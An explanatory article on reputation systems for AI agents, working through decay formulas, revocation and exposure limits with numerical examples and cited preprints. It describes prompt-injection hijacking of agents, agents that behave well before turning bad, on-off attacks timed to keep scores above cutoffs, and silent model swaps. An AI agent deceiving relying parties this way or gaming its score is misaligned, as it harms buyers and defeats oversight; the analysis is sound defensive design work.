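# Reputation systems for AI agents: how trust decays, how it is revoked, and how damage from a compromised agent is limited

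## What a reputation system for AI agents does

A reputation system collects reports about how participants in a market or network have behaved and shows them to others deciding whom to deal with. eBay's seller ratings are a familiar example. Developers now build such systems for AI agents, which are AI systems that act through tools, payments or messages with little human review of each step. One agent may hire another to translate a contract, buy data from it or hand it part of a larger job, and often its only information about the other agent is that agent's record.

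An attacker may take over an agent that has served its customers honestly for months, leaving its good reputation score unchanged. This is a risk for relying parties, the people, services or agents that use the agent's record to decide what to allow. Designers have three main ways to keep them from relying on that record for too long or too heavily. They can give evidence less weight as it ages, which is called decay. They can revoke the agent by withdrawing its standing or credentials before they expire. They can also set hard limits on how much damage one agent can do, whatever its score. Most of the work that applies these ideas to AI agents dates from 2025 and 2026 and consists of preprints, simulations and draft standards.

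### The basic cycle

After an agent does a job, the parties who dealt with it report how the job went. Someone turns the reports into a reputation score, a number or record that summarises the agent's past conduct and that others can see. The next relying party reads the score and decides what to let the agent do, which leads to another job and another report.

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes a working reputation service called Cairn, which follows a cycle called "check-use-rate". Before an agent uses a tool, a data source or another agent, it looks up the score in Cairn. Afterwards it submits a rating from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless), with a weight for the strength of the evidence (1.0 for direct use, 0.5 for inspection only). In Cairn's add-on for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a small language model reads each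 tool call with an excerpt of the result and writes the rating for the agent. The excerpt may contain text meant to sway the model, so Cairn's rubric gives a 0 to any content that tries to issue instructions.

ERC-8004, a proposed standard for agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, supports the same cycle without a central operator. It defines three public registries, for identities, feedback and independent checks of an agent's work. Once an agent registers, a client can look through its feedback, hire it and leave new feedback for later clients to read. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) notes that the standard imposes no single rule for turning feedback into a score, so different marketplaces can score the same feedback differently.

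In the preprint *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) counted more than 170,000 registered agents and more than 150,000 feedback records on three blockchains between the system's launch in late January 2026 and 13 May. But only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file with at least one live service behind it, and the registry for independent checks had no confirmed deployment on the main networks. They conclude that the feedback registry cannot work as a trust signal in its current form, partly because so many reviewers look like Sybil identities (multiple identities that one party secretly runs).

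Relying parties' decisions also affect what evidence is collected next. Chard and colleagues simulated three rules for choosing which agent to call, and measured how well the resulting scores identified agents that always gave wrong answers. They used F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing a bad agent and flagging a good one. F1 was 1.00 when agents were chosen at random, 0.94 when they were chosen in proportion to score, and 0.07 under a hard filter, which sent work only to agents with a score of at least 0.5 and a minimum of supporting evidence. Under the filter, suspected agents were no longer called, so they received no new ratings that could confirm they were bad. The filter may still protect the buyers who use it, but it leaves very little evidence for anyone else.

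### Reputation, trust and credentials

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework that proposes mechanisms but does not test them, distinguishes reputation from trust. Reputation is the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, while trust is a private threshold that each delegator sets for itself and for the task at hand. An agent with a given record can therefore be good enough to draft an email but not to trade shares. The threshold can also determine how much an agent may do once it has the job, with value caps and compulsory oversight for agents of low standing, which the framework calls graduated authority.

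A single number is a poor basis for such a threshold. In their model of an agent market, Gatta and colleagues track both how good the ratings are and how much evidence supports them. A score of 0.95 from four jobs should count for less than the same score from five hundred. The kind of job matters too, since Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can inflate its record by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Even an accurate score does not determine how much money a buyer should risk. *AgentValve* (2026), a preprint on payment authorization, points out that an agent that converts a public score directly into a payment decision may expose an arbitrarily large sum, because the reputation mechanism sets no limit.

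Credentials are separate from reputation. A credential is signed data, such as a certificate or an access token, that shows who an agent is or what it may do. The certificates behind secure websites, for example, identify the operator of a service but don't show how well the service performs. Pelto (2026), in *NirvanAI Behavioral Trust Protocol (NBTP)*, adds that an agent can hold valid credentials and still behave maliciously, because its behaviour can change without any change to its keys. (This is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, that expired on 6 October 2026.) Tomašev and colleagues connect this to the confused deputy problem, in which an outsider without access tricks a program that has access into misusing it.

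When an agent is compromised, a reputation score is more useful than a credential only because the score eventually changes. The agent keeps the score of a good one until it does a job badly and someone reports it.

### How an agent with a good record becomes dangerous

A compromised agent no longer serves its stated purpose because someone has hijacked it, altered it or persuaded it to work for someone else. This can happen in at least four ways, and in each case the agent's old record remains unless someone removes it.

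An attacker can hijack an agent through injected instructions without access to its keys or servers. The attacker plants text in an email, web page or code repository that the agent will read, and the agent follows the text as though its user had written it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a preprint from the AI security company Gray Swan AI, Meta and other organisations, reports on a public contest in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models date from 2025, and their successors may do better. The contest has continued in rounds up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), with scenarios that include data theft and unintended payments.

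A 0.5% success rate per attempt is still unsafe because attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, a hundred of them would produce at least one success about 39% of the time.

The model behind an agent can also change while the agent's name stays the same. An owner may swap in a cheaper model, an update may shift the agent's behaviour, or someone may tamper with the extra training that adapts the model to its task. *ARMS* (2025), a proposal for scoring contributors to open-source software, recommends that a reputation system distinguish between the model family, the deployed version, the software wrapped around it, and the person or organisation that operates the agent. Otherwise, a new version inherits an older version's score, or an honest operator takes the blame for someone else's faulty wrapper.

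Under ERC-8004, an agent's identity is a token that records the blockchain address controlling it. A thief who obtains the private key to that address can act under the agent's name and benefit from its whole history. The token is also transferable, so an owner could sell a well-rated identity to a stranger. To protect payments, a transfer clears the agent's payout address, and setting a new one requires a signature proving control of the new wallet (Xiong et al.). This would hardly stop a thief, who can sign for his own wallet.

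Sometimes nobody breaks in at all, and the owner cashes in. Gatta and colleagues analyse this case in a theoretical model. Let *v* be the value of the business that the agent's reputation brings it in one period, θ the share of that value a dishonest owner could take, *f* the share an honest owner earns as a fee, *c* the cost of doing the work properly, and κ the cost of starting again afterwards. If the owner has put down no deposit that it could lose, the immediate gain from cheating instead of working honestly is

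(θ − *f*) × *v* − κ + *c*

With θ = 0.9, *f* = 0.1, κ = $100 and *c* = $20 (numbers chosen for illustration), an agent gains $80 by cheating when it handles $200 and $720 when it handles $1,000. Since *v* rises with reputation, so does the gain from cheating. The formula leaves out the future income that a cheating agent gives up, which also rises with reputation. The full model compares the two, and the outcome depends partly on how easily the owner can return under a new identity and how much the owner values later income.

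These cases call for different remedies. The prospect of a ruined reputation may restrain an owner, but not a hijacker or a key thief, because the reputation belongs to someone else. The cases can all look the same to a buyer at first, since in each one an agent that had done good work starts doing bad work. Chard and colleagues simulated this pattern with "camouflage" agents, which answered correctly for a set number of jobs and wrongly after that. Cairn's scoring caught 95% of them within the simulated period, and the rest when the simulation ran longer. But it could catch them only after they had done bad jobs, and a buyer bears the loss from each one.

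### Why copying and speed matter

Reputation systems for human sellers rely on the fact that a person has one body, works at a limited pace and cannot easily disappear. None of this holds for software. The law article *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes how AI agents can split into swarms, exist for only one task, and keep the same name while someone replaces their weights, instructions and memory. If an agent with a good record becomes two copies, it isn't obvious which copy should inherit the record.

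It is equally unclear whom to punish. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and suppose that Anna always gets the blame. Punishing Anna won't deter Betty unless Betty cares about her sister. Similarly, a bad rating for one copy of an agent may have little effect on whatever controls the other copies.

Copying is already routine. On Ethereum, Xiong and colleagues found that 446 batch transactions had created 15,607 agent identities, 48.3% of the total, and that the largest batch held 182. Many of these identities were probably empty placeholders, but the figures show how little effort it takes to create a new identity. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a preprint on agent identity, warns that bad actors can use cloned or model-swapped agents to get around reputation systems. Copies are also likely to share weaknesses, so a planted instruction that hijacks one may well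 hijack the rest.

The faster an agent works, the more harm it can do before others learn to avoid it. A plumber who turns dishonest might cheat two or three customers before people hear about it, while an agent that finishes a job every three minutes can cheat dozens in a morning. Reports of bad jobs can arrive as fast as the jobs themselves, but they help only if buyers notice the failures quickly and relying parties act on the reports.

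### A running example

Take a provider agent, P, with 500 clean jobs behind it. P does 20 jobs an hour at $10 each, so buyers entrust it with $200 an hour, and it must keep a score of at least 0.8 to go on working. Then an attacker hijacks it, and from that moment every job is a total loss to the buyer. Unless stated otherwise, buyers report each failure at once. A simple sum gives the damage:

loss = value handled per hour × (hours of detection + hours of grace + hours of propagation)

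Detection lasts from the hijack until the score falls below 0.8 or someone notices the problem another way. The grace period is the time between when a revocation is announced and when it takes full effect. Propagation is the time it takes for the news to reach every relying party, some of whom may still be using an old copy of the score. An exposure cap limits the value at risk with P at one time before anyone has confirmed the outcomes, and can stop the loss sooner.

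This formula is a simplification for this example, not a result from the literature. It assumes that P's pace and prices stay constant, although an attacker controlling P would have good reason to take bigger jobs and work faster. It also counts only the money lost on P's own jobs, not stolen data or bad output that buyers have already passed on to others.

Suppose the score is the share of good jobs among all jobs, with every job counting equally. After 125 failures, P has 500 good jobs out of 625, a score of exactly 0.8, and keeps working. The 126th failure takes the score below the line, after 6.3 hours and $1,260 in losses to buyers. An hour of grace and half an hour of propagation would add $300. If P had started with only 50 clean jobs, 13 failures would have been enough, taking 39 minutes and costing buyers $130. Under this way of scoring, the hijacker can ruin nearly ten times as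 many jobs before the score drops below the line because P has a longer good record.

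## How a score fades with time

Because P had a long clean record, its hijacker had more than six hours before the score fell below 0.8. Decay shortens that time by making old jobs count for less than recent ones. How much it helps depends on the score's formula and on whether old jobs lose weight with each new job or with each hour.

### The beta reputation score

Many reputation systems, including two recent ones for AI agents, calculate scores with a formula from Jøsang and Ismail's *The Beta Reputation System* (2002). The score predicts how likely the agent is to do its next job well.

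Suppose the agent does each job well with a fixed probability *p* that nobody knows. Before any reports arrive, every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. A given *p* would produce *r* good reports and *s* bad ones with a probability proportional to pʳ(1 − p)ˢ, so once those reports are in, each value of *p* deserves weight in that proportion. (The resulting curve is a beta distribution, hence the name.) The score is the average value of *p* under these weights:

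score = ∫ pʳ⁺¹(1 − p)ˢ dp ÷ ∫ pʳ(1 − p)ˢ dp

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. For whole numbers *a* and *b*, the integral of pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ over that range is a! b! / (a + b + 1)!. Substituting this above and below the line and cancelling leaves

score = (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

The score counts two imaginary jobs for every agent, one good and one bad. A newcomer therefore scores 0.5, an agent with four clean jobs scores 0.83, and P, with its 500 clean jobs, scores 0.998. Without the imaginary jobs, the last two would both score 1.0.

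A narrower curve means a more certain prediction. Seven good jobs and one bad give a score of 0.8, and so do 799 good and 199 bad. But the standard deviation is 0.12 in the first case and 0.013 in the second, so the first agent's true success rate could easily be 0.7 or 0.9.

A report can count partly toward *r* and partly toward *s*. A client who was half satisfied, for example, can add 0.5 to each. Jøsang and Ismail also suggest giving reports on expensive jobs more weight, so that trivial transactions have little influence on the score.

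For P, this formula changes almost nothing. Its score falls below 0.8 just one failure sooner than the plain share of good jobs did. After 124 failures the score is 501/626, just above 0.8, and the 125th takes it to 501/627, just below. By then, buyers have lost $1,250 in six and a quarter hours.

### Adding a forgetting factor

The derivation assumes that *p* never changes, and a hijack breaks that assumption. Jøsang and Ismail therefore add a forgetting factor, λ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the old evidence each time a new report arrives:

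new *r* = λ × old *r* + the good part of the new report

new *s* = λ × old *s* + the bad part of the new report

With λ = 1 all reports count equally, and with λ = 0 only the latest report counts. For values in between, a report's weight is λ after one further job, λ² after two, and so on. The operator needs to store only the two running totals, not the whole history.

The factor also limits how much evidence an agent can accumulate. The weights 1 + λ + λ² + … add up to 1 / (1 − λ), which is 100 when λ is 0.99, so P's record never holds more than 100 jobs' worth of evidence, however long P works. Each report fades gradually, losing half its weight after 69 further jobs and keeping 37% of it after 100. In a long record, the latest 100 jobs carry about 63% of the total weight, and older jobs carry the rest.

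This decay means that no agent can get a perfect score. With λ = 0.99 the highest possible score is 101/102, or 0.990. With λ = 0.9 it is 11/12, or 0.917, so a buyer who insisted on 0.95 would turn every agent away. In *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009) prove a bound on the evidence behind such a score and point out that strong certainty may also be out of reach, however well the agent behaves.

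With λ = 0.99, P's *r* after 500 clean jobs is 99.3 instead of 500, and its score is 0.990. Each failure removes 1% of the remaining good evidence and adds one point to the bad evidence. The score is 0.803 after 21 failures and 0.795 after 22. Buyers lose $220 in 66 minutes, less than a fifth of the loss without decay.

Decay helps more when an agent has a longer record. If P had started with 5,000 clean jobs and no decay, the hijacker could have failed 1,250 jobs, at a cost of $12,500, before the score dropped below the line. With the forgetting factor, it would still take 22 failures.

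Faster forgetting brings the score down sooner, but it can also give a single failure too much weight. ElSalamouny and colleagues give the example of an agent with five good jobs followed by one bad. The ordinary beta score falls from 0.86 to 0.75. With a forgetting factor of 0.5, it falls from 0.75 to just under 0.5, which rates the agent as about equally likely to succeed or fail at the next job.

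### What forgetting costs

If old jobs quickly lose weight in the score, so do the bad ones among them. Suppose P's score has just fallen to 0.795, and P goes back to working properly for buyers who accept a lower score. Its score is above 0.9 again after 77 good jobs, which take less than four hours at P's usual pace.

Without decay, P would need 634 good jobs, or nearly 32 hours of work, to raise its score above 0.9 after its 125 failures. If the owner has removed the hijacker and repaired the agent, everyone should want a quick recovery. But the hijacker may still be in control and doing honest work for an afternoon. The score is the same in both cases, and the owner of a dishonest agent could keep restoring its score indefinitely by alternating good and bad conduct.

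Forgetting also does not always make predictions more accurate. ElSalamouny and colleagues compared the beta score with a model of an agent that moves between hidden states, each with its own success rate (1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0 in their example). When the agent was more likely to change state than to stay in it, predictions were best with as little forgetting as possible, because recent jobs were weak predictors of the next one. When the agent usually stayed in the same state, some forgetting helped, although the error was sensitive to the amount. For an agent that never changed state, forgetting could only make predictions less accurate.

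Hijacks are presumably rare compared with jobs, so they fall in the range where forgetting helps. The analysis assumes that the agent keeps moving between its states, so it is a better fit for an agent that breaks down and recovers than for one that stays hijacked. It also measures prediction errors rather than money lost, and a buyer may reasonably accept somewhat worse predictions on ordinary days in return for a faster warning.

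### Counting jobs or counting hours

A system can let evidence fade with time instead of only when a new job comes in. It usually does this by setting a half-life, the time a report takes to lose half its weight. After *t* days, a report with a half-life of *h* days keeps 2^(−*t*/*h*) of its original weight.

Cairn, the reputation service from Chard and colleagues, works this way, with a half-life of three days. It first shrinks the totals *r* and *s* according to the time since the last report, then adds the new one and takes the beta score. It also calculates a confidence, *c* = *n* / (*n* + 3), where *n* is the weight of evidence that remains. The published score is a blend:

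published score = *c* × beta score + (1 − *c*) × 0.5

A single report of total failure lowers a newcomer's beta score to 0.33. But the confidence is only 0.25, so the published score falls no further than 0.458. So one hostile or mistaken report can't do much harm.

A three-day half-life causes hardly any decay for an agent as fast as P, which finishes a job every three minutes. In that time, its old evidence loses about 0.05% of its weight. If P did its 500 clean jobs back to back before the hijack, it would take 107 failures under Cairn's formula to bring the score below 0.8, compared with 125 with no decay and 22 with a factor of 0.99 per job. If P had been working round the clock for several weeks, its record would hold about 2,080 jobs' worth of evidence, and the hijacker could fail about 460 jobs, worth $4,600, before the score fell below 0.8.

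A slow agent has the opposite problem. If it does one flawless job a week and receives a full-weight rating each time, each rating loses 80% of its weight before the next one arrives, so the record never holds more than 1.25 jobs' worth of evidence. The agent's published score peaks at 0.56 and its confidence at 0.29. By default, Cairn doesn't recommend agents with confidence below 0.3, so it would never recommend this one.

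Measuring decay by the number of jobs completed treats fast and slow agents alike, but it lets an agent control how quickly its failures fade. A hijacker who wants to offset 22 failures can rush through 77 tiny jobs honestly, unless the system gives small jobs less weight. If the half-life is set in hours, the hijacker can still wait for the failures to fade but can't speed up the decay.

### What happens to an idle agent

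Agents often go without work for days or months, and their models, owners or keys may change in the meantime. If evidence fades only when an agent takes new jobs, an idle agent's score stays the same, so an attacker could take over an agent that has been dormant for a year and use its old reputation.

If evidence fades with time, the result depends on what the formula shrinks. Johnson's *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a preprint that proposes rules for knowledge bases written and reviewed by AI agents, shrinks everything, including the two imaginary jobs. With α for *r* + 1 and β for *s* + 1, the totals after *t* idle rounds are

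α × e^(−δ*t*) and β × e^(−δ*t*)

where δ is the rate of decay. The score is α / (α + β), and since both totals shrink by the same proportion, it doesn't move. Only the amount of evidence behind it falls.

Cairn shrinks the real evidence but not the imaginary jobs. The score changes little for a long time, because 250 good jobs and two imaginary ones still give a score near 1. Once the real evidence has shrunk to the equivalent of a few jobs, the score moves towards 0.5. A third possibility is to change the score directly, for example by halving its distance from 0.5 every three days, regardless of how much evidence supports it.

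The table shows what would happen to an idle agent that starts with 500 clean jobs' worth of evidence. The half-life is three days wherever decay depends on time.

| What fades | At the start | After 3 days | After 10 days | After 30 days | Falls below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing until the next job | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 | never |
| All totals, including the imaginary jobs (Johnson's formula) | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 | never |
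| Real evidence only (beta score) | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.981 | 0.598 | after 22 days |
| Real evidence only, blended with confidence (Cairn's formula) | 0.995 | 0.990 | 0.953 | 0.514 | after 18 days |
| The score itself | 0.998 | 0.749 | 0.549 | 0.500 | after 2 days |

The first two rows look the same, but a failure after the agent returns would affect them very differently. In the first, it would barely change the score. In the second, α and β together have shrunk from 502 to about 0.5 after 30 days, which is less than the 2 that a newcomer starts with. A single failure would then cut the score from 0.998 to 0.33, and a buyer who saw only the 0.998 would not know how little evidence supported it.

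This is also a weakness in Johnson's own protocol. Its reputation scores help to determine how much each agent's vote counts, and Johnson writes that decay makes sustained participation necessary for keeping high influence. But the formula for voting weight uses the score and ignores the amount of evidence. An idle reviewer's own record therefore adds as much to its voting weight as before. (The other part of the weight comes from EigenTrust, which calculates trust across the whole network.)

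It is better to publish the confidence next to the score, as Cairn does, or to let low confidence reduce the score. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) also combines decay with confidence in its design for MagMell, a system that so far exists only as a specification.

Moving the score itself is the strictest of these rules for good agents, and it is hard to justify statistically, because two quiet days are not evidence that a reliable agent has become worse. The rule also helps bad agents, since a score of 0.2 would rise to 0.35 in three days without any work. A designer could avoid this by moving every score towards 0 instead of 0.5, but then a careful agent that seldom gets work would eventually rank below a newcomer.

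Buyers who keep copies of old scores may not notice this fading. Chard and colleagues simulated an agent during a quiet period and found that a buyer who looked up the live score each time saw a smooth decline. A buyer with a stored copy saw no change until the next rating came in, and then a sudden drop. The researchers recommend treating each score as a reading taken at a particular time and looking it up again before acting on it.

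*DRF* (2025), a framework for filtering out unreliable AI agents, uses "decay" to mean deducting points after poor work, rather than the fading of a score as its evidence ages.

### Averages, windows and expiry dates

Some systems leave out the imaginary jobs and keep a single running number, known as an exponential average. In Attestix, a toolkit for agent identity and reputation, each new result makes up 8% of the score and the old score the other 92%, according to its *Reputation Scoring Guide*. A success counts as 1, a partial success as 0.5 and a failure as 0.

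This is close to a beta score with a forgetting factor of 0.92, except that it doesn't record how much evidence there is. It also reacts very quickly. P's score would fall below 0.8 at the third failure, after $30 in losses, and ten good jobs would bring it back above 0.9. An honest agent's score would fall just as far after three bad jobs in a row.

The guide also claims that the scores of agents with no recent interactions drift towards neutral. An average that changes only when a result arrives can't do that without a separate rule based on time, which the guide doesn't give.

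A sliding window counts the latest jobs equally and ignores the rest. ElSalamouny and colleagues mention it as an alternative to exponential decay. With a window of 100 jobs, P's beta score falls below 0.8 after 20 failures, about as fast as with a decay factor of 0.99. Recovery is different because each new good job at first pushes an old good job out of the window, so the score stays flat for 80 jobs. The 81st pushes out a failure and brings the score back above 0.8.

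| Method | Failures until P is below 0.8 | Good jobs to return to 0.8 | Good jobs to rise above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta score, no forgetting | 125 | 3 | 634 |
| Beta score, factor 0.99 per job | 22 | 3 | 77 |
| Beta score, window of 100 jobs | 20 | 81 | 91 |
| Exponential average, 8% per job | 3 | 2 | 10 |

The window detects the hijack as fast as the forgetting factor does, and it keeps P below the line for much longer afterwards. The operator has to store the last 100 results instead of two totals, but this takes little extra storage. However, when an agent's failures leave the window, its score can jump for reasons unrelated to its recent work, and an attacker can count the jobs until that happens.

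Fixed expiry is a sliding window measured in time. Every report counts in full until it reaches a certain age, say 30 days, and then disappears. It's easy to explain, but it wouldn't have helped P's buyers. All 500 clean jobs could easily fall within the last 30 days, so the hijacker would still get 125 failures. If P had worked round the clock all month, the window would hold 14,400 jobs and the hijacker would get 2,880 failures.

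An idle agent under fixed expiry keeps its full score until its reports begin to expire. If P did its 500 jobs in one 25-hour stretch and then stopped, its score would stay near 1 for a month. It would fall below 0.8 only when two of the 500 reports were left, and a few minutes later it would reach 0.5.

### What the simulations found

Chard and colleagues tested Cairn's scoring in simulations with 100 random seeds, using a slightly more cautious confidence formula (5 in place of the 3). For agents that answered correctly only part of the time, final scores differed from true accuracy by 0.017 on average. A score of 0.7 meant roughly seven correct answers in ten, at least when most raters were honest.

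Forgetting also had a drawback in the case of the camouflage agents, which started well and then turned bad. When other agents chose whom to call in proportion to score, an agent that had been caught received little work. As the bad reports about it faded, it became a candidate again. Each time this happened, another buyer called it and received bad work before it was flagged again.

Cairn's formula determines how fast this happens. An agent with 20 bad reports has a published score of 0.10. After nine idle days its score is 0.37, which more than triples its chance of getting work relative to an agent whose score hasn't changed. Waiting can bring the score close to 0.5 but never all the way, so a buyer who refuses every agent below 0.5 is safe from those that merely wait.

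The published results include no run without decay and no comparison of half-lives. They don't show how much of Cairn's success against camouflage agents is due to decay, or whether a half-life of three days is better than one day or thirty.

Johnson tested *Deliberative Curation* with 100 simulated agents over 500 rounds, using 30 random seeds for each configuration. The agents reviewed 1,000 items for a shared knowledge base, half of which were good. In the milder scenario, 40% of the agents voted honestly, and the others were lazy, malicious, broken, sycophantic or strategic. Some built up trust before exploiting it. In the harsher scenario, only 25% were honest.

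Johnson measured precision, the share of accepted items that were actually good. In the milder scenario, precision was 0.826 for the full protocol and 0.791 for a simple majority vote. In the harsher one, it was 0.807 and 0.740. When Johnson removed reputation from the voting weights, precision fell to 0.794 and 0.738, about the level of the majority vote. Reputation therefore improved precision, and did so by more when there were more bad agents. Hiding the votes until everyone had voted had an even larger effect, since precision dropped to 0.744 and 0.721 without it.

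The agents earned reputation mostly by voting with the weighted majority, and the simulation reversed 15% of these signals at random to imitate errors. A high score was therefore a sign of agreement with other agents and only indirect evidence of good judgement.

Johnson used a decay rate of 0.01 per round throughout, without testing other rates or turning decay off, and says that 0.01 may not be the best choice. Agents' records also covered fewer votes than this rate might suggest. An average agent voted only about once in ten rounds, since each round had two new items with five reviewers each. Its evidence lost nearly 10% of its weight between votes, so by the formula its record could hold little more than ten votes' worth. Johnson warns that under strong decay, honest agents can lose their standing when they take a break, while malicious agents keep their scores up by being very active.

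Forgetting also can't help with the first bad job, because no bad job is on record yet. *MiniRep*, a preprint by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), tries to address this with a method that has several AI agents answer the same question, then combines the answers according to each agent's record and the quality of its current answer. On a set of mathematics problems with some agents under an attacker's control, the combined answer was right 62.0% of the time, against 54.4% for the best of seven other methods, which included beta reputation. But the method needs several answers to compare, and a buyer who hires P alone to translate a contract has only one.

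## Who sets the rate of decay, and by what rules

The choice of decay rate benefits some people and harms others. Faster decay gives buyers earlier warning, but it also helps dishonest owners by making their past failures count for less.

Slow decay favours established agents. Suppose an agent with 5,000 clean jobs becomes careless and starts failing one job in ten, while a newcomer does the same number of new jobs without failing any. Without decay, the newcomer's beta score overtakes the careless agent's after 223 jobs. With a decay factor of 0.99, it does so after 31.

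Cairn's three-day half-life was too short for an agent with one job a week. If an agent does one flawless job every *T* days and the half-life is *h* days, its record never holds more than 1 / (1 − 2^(−*T*/*h*)) jobs' worth of evidence. The agent needs three jobs' worth to reach a beta score of 0.8, so *h* must be at least 1.7 times *T*. An agent with one job a week needs a half-life of about 12 days, and one with a job a month needs 51 days, while five minutes would be enough for P.

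### Matching the rate to the work

A single half-life is therefore a poor fit for a marketplace that offers both translation and legal review. A platform could set one for each kind of task, based on how often a typical agent does that task and how long failures take to show up. A bad translation may be noticed within minutes, while a badly drafted contract may cause no trouble for a year. If decay were counted from the date of the job, with a half-life of 12 days, a report on that contract filed a year later would have less than a billionth of its original weight, so late reports should start to decay only when they arrive.

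Separate records also stop an agent from using good work of one kind to hide bad work of another. Nomotic's *Dynamic Trust*, the documentation for a commercial governance product, describes scores that rise and fall separately for each aspect of an agent's conduct, as well as an overall score.

Buyers can also limit how old a score may be when they use it. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) recommends a maximum age of 24 hours for read-only requests, five minutes for actions that change something outside the agent, and 30 seconds for purchases. Hood, who works for Nomotic, submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force as an individual draft. These limits don't apply to the evidence behind the score, so a score calculated ten seconds ago may be based entirely on last year's jobs.

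### The on-off attack

In an on-off attack, an agent misbehaves until its score is close to the cutoff, then behaves well or waits while the record of its misbehavior fades, and then starts again. It never needs a new identity, and it can continue for as long as buyers look only at the score.

Suppose P's owner turns dishonest. A proper job costs him $6 in computing, so he makes an extra $6 whenever he takes the $10 and delivers rubbish. With a forgetting factor of 0.99 and equal weights, he can cheat on one job in six indefinitely without P's score falling below 0.8. That earns him an extra $1,000 per 1,000 jobs.

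The usual remedy is to give failures more weight than successes. The table shows what happens when each failure counts as one, five or ten bad jobs. It assumes the owner spaces his cheating evenly. The last column gives the average score of an honest agent that fails 3% of its jobs by accident.

| Weight of a failure | Failures a hijacker needs to bring P below 0.8 | Jobs the owner can cheat on and stay at 0.8 or above | Extra profit per 1,000 jobs | Honest agent's score |
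|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 1 in 6 | $1,000 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 in 25 | $240 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 in 55 | $109 | 0.76 |

A weight of five removes about three quarters of the profit. A weight of ten removes more, but it also shuts out the honest agent. No weight turns the profit into a loss, because an owner who stays above the line keeps all his customers. For cheating to cost him money, a lower score has to reduce his work or his prices even while he stays above the line, or he has to post a deposit that he can lose.

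A higher threshold has much the same effect as a heavier weight. With equal weights and a threshold of 0.945, the hijacker is also limited to five failures. But a newcomer would need 18 clean jobs to qualify, compared with four under a weight of five and a threshold of 0.8.

Another option is to let failures fade more slowly than successes. If good reports keep the factor of 0.99 and bad ones get 0.999, the owner can cheat on only one job in 44. This helps little after a sudden hijack, when it still takes 20 failures to bring P below 0.8. Heavy weights limit the first burst of bad jobs, and slow fading makes the burst harder to repeat.

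In Nomotic's product, a successful action adds 0.01 to an agent's trust score and a rule violation subtracts 0.05. Five successes cancel one violation, so an agent can break the rules in one action out of six without a net loss of trust. This is as lenient as the first row of the table, although the documentation presents the ratio as a way to stop agents from building up trust with easy tasks. The product also tracks the direction of the score and treats an agent in steady decline with more caution, which should make long runs of cheating harder.

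According to the same documentation, the scores of idle agents drift back towards a neutral 0.5 at 0.01 an hour. An agent at 0.4 would therefore take ten hours to reach 0.5, if scores also drift upwards.

### Violations that never fade completely

Some violations are too serious to forget at the usual rate. If an agent has stolen a customer's data, a month of good translations is weak evidence that it won't do so again. A designer can set a minimum weight below which such a violation never decays.

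A small change in the floor can determine whether P ever recovers. With a factor of 0.99, P's good record can count for at most 100 jobs, so if a theft leaves a permanent weight of 24 bad jobs, P can still get back to 0.802. With a weight of 25, it can never get above 0.795. A buyer who requires 0.8 has then banned P for life, and it would be more honest to revoke the agent openly and let its owner appeal. A permanent mark also hurts an owner whose agent someone else hijacked, and it gives every marked owner a reason to return under a new name.

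### When the model changes under an old score

An old score is weak evidence about an agent whose owner has just changed its model or prompt. Antoine (2026), in *The Shape-Shifting Agent*, gives the example of an agent that charges $2,000 per code audit and has a reputation score of 800. Its owner switches to a cheaper model, the score stays at 800, and the client discovers the change when an audit misses a serious bug. The owner could also keep the model and replace the prompt with one that produces plausible reports faster.

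Cyberpaisa's *ERC-8172* proposes an optional delay on configuration changes for agents registered under ERC-8004. Normally the owner can change the link to an agent's configuration file instantly. Under the proposal, the owner queues the new link, a notice appears on the blockchain, and the change takes effect only after a set number of blocks. Clients can use that time to pause work or test the agent again. A delay of 300 blocks on Ethereum gives them about an hour.

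The proposal sets no minimum delay, so a contract can set it to zero. It also covers only the link and, as Antoine points out, leaves out other settings. Writing in March 2026 for a company that sells monitoring tools, he adds that a delay is useless if nobody is watching. A more basic gap is that an owner can replace the model on his own server without changing anything on the blockchain.

Even an announced change requires a rule for what happens to the score. A full reset would discourage owners from installing security updates, while carrying everything over would give the new version a reputation it hasn't earned. A compromise is to keep a tenth of the good evidence. P's score would then fall from 0.990 to about 0.92. P could keep working, but two failures by the new version, rather than 22, would bring the score below 0.8.

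When an owner updates an agent, the bad evidence should keep its full weight. If an update reduced the weight of both good and bad evidence, an owner whose agent had just failed 22 jobs could publish a trivial update and bring the agent's score back above 0.9 after 18 good jobs instead of 77.

### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) released open-source tools that combine scores, decay, quarantine and automatic revocation. Under the scoring rules in Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026), a draft specification dated 17 May, every agent starts at 500 on a scale from 0 to 1000. Five aspects of its conduct make up the score: policy compliance and security (25% each), output quality (20%), and use of resources and dealings with other agents (15% each). By default, each report moves the score for one aspect a tenth of the way towards the reported value.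 The draft suggests allowing actions at 500 or above and automatically revoking credentials below 300.

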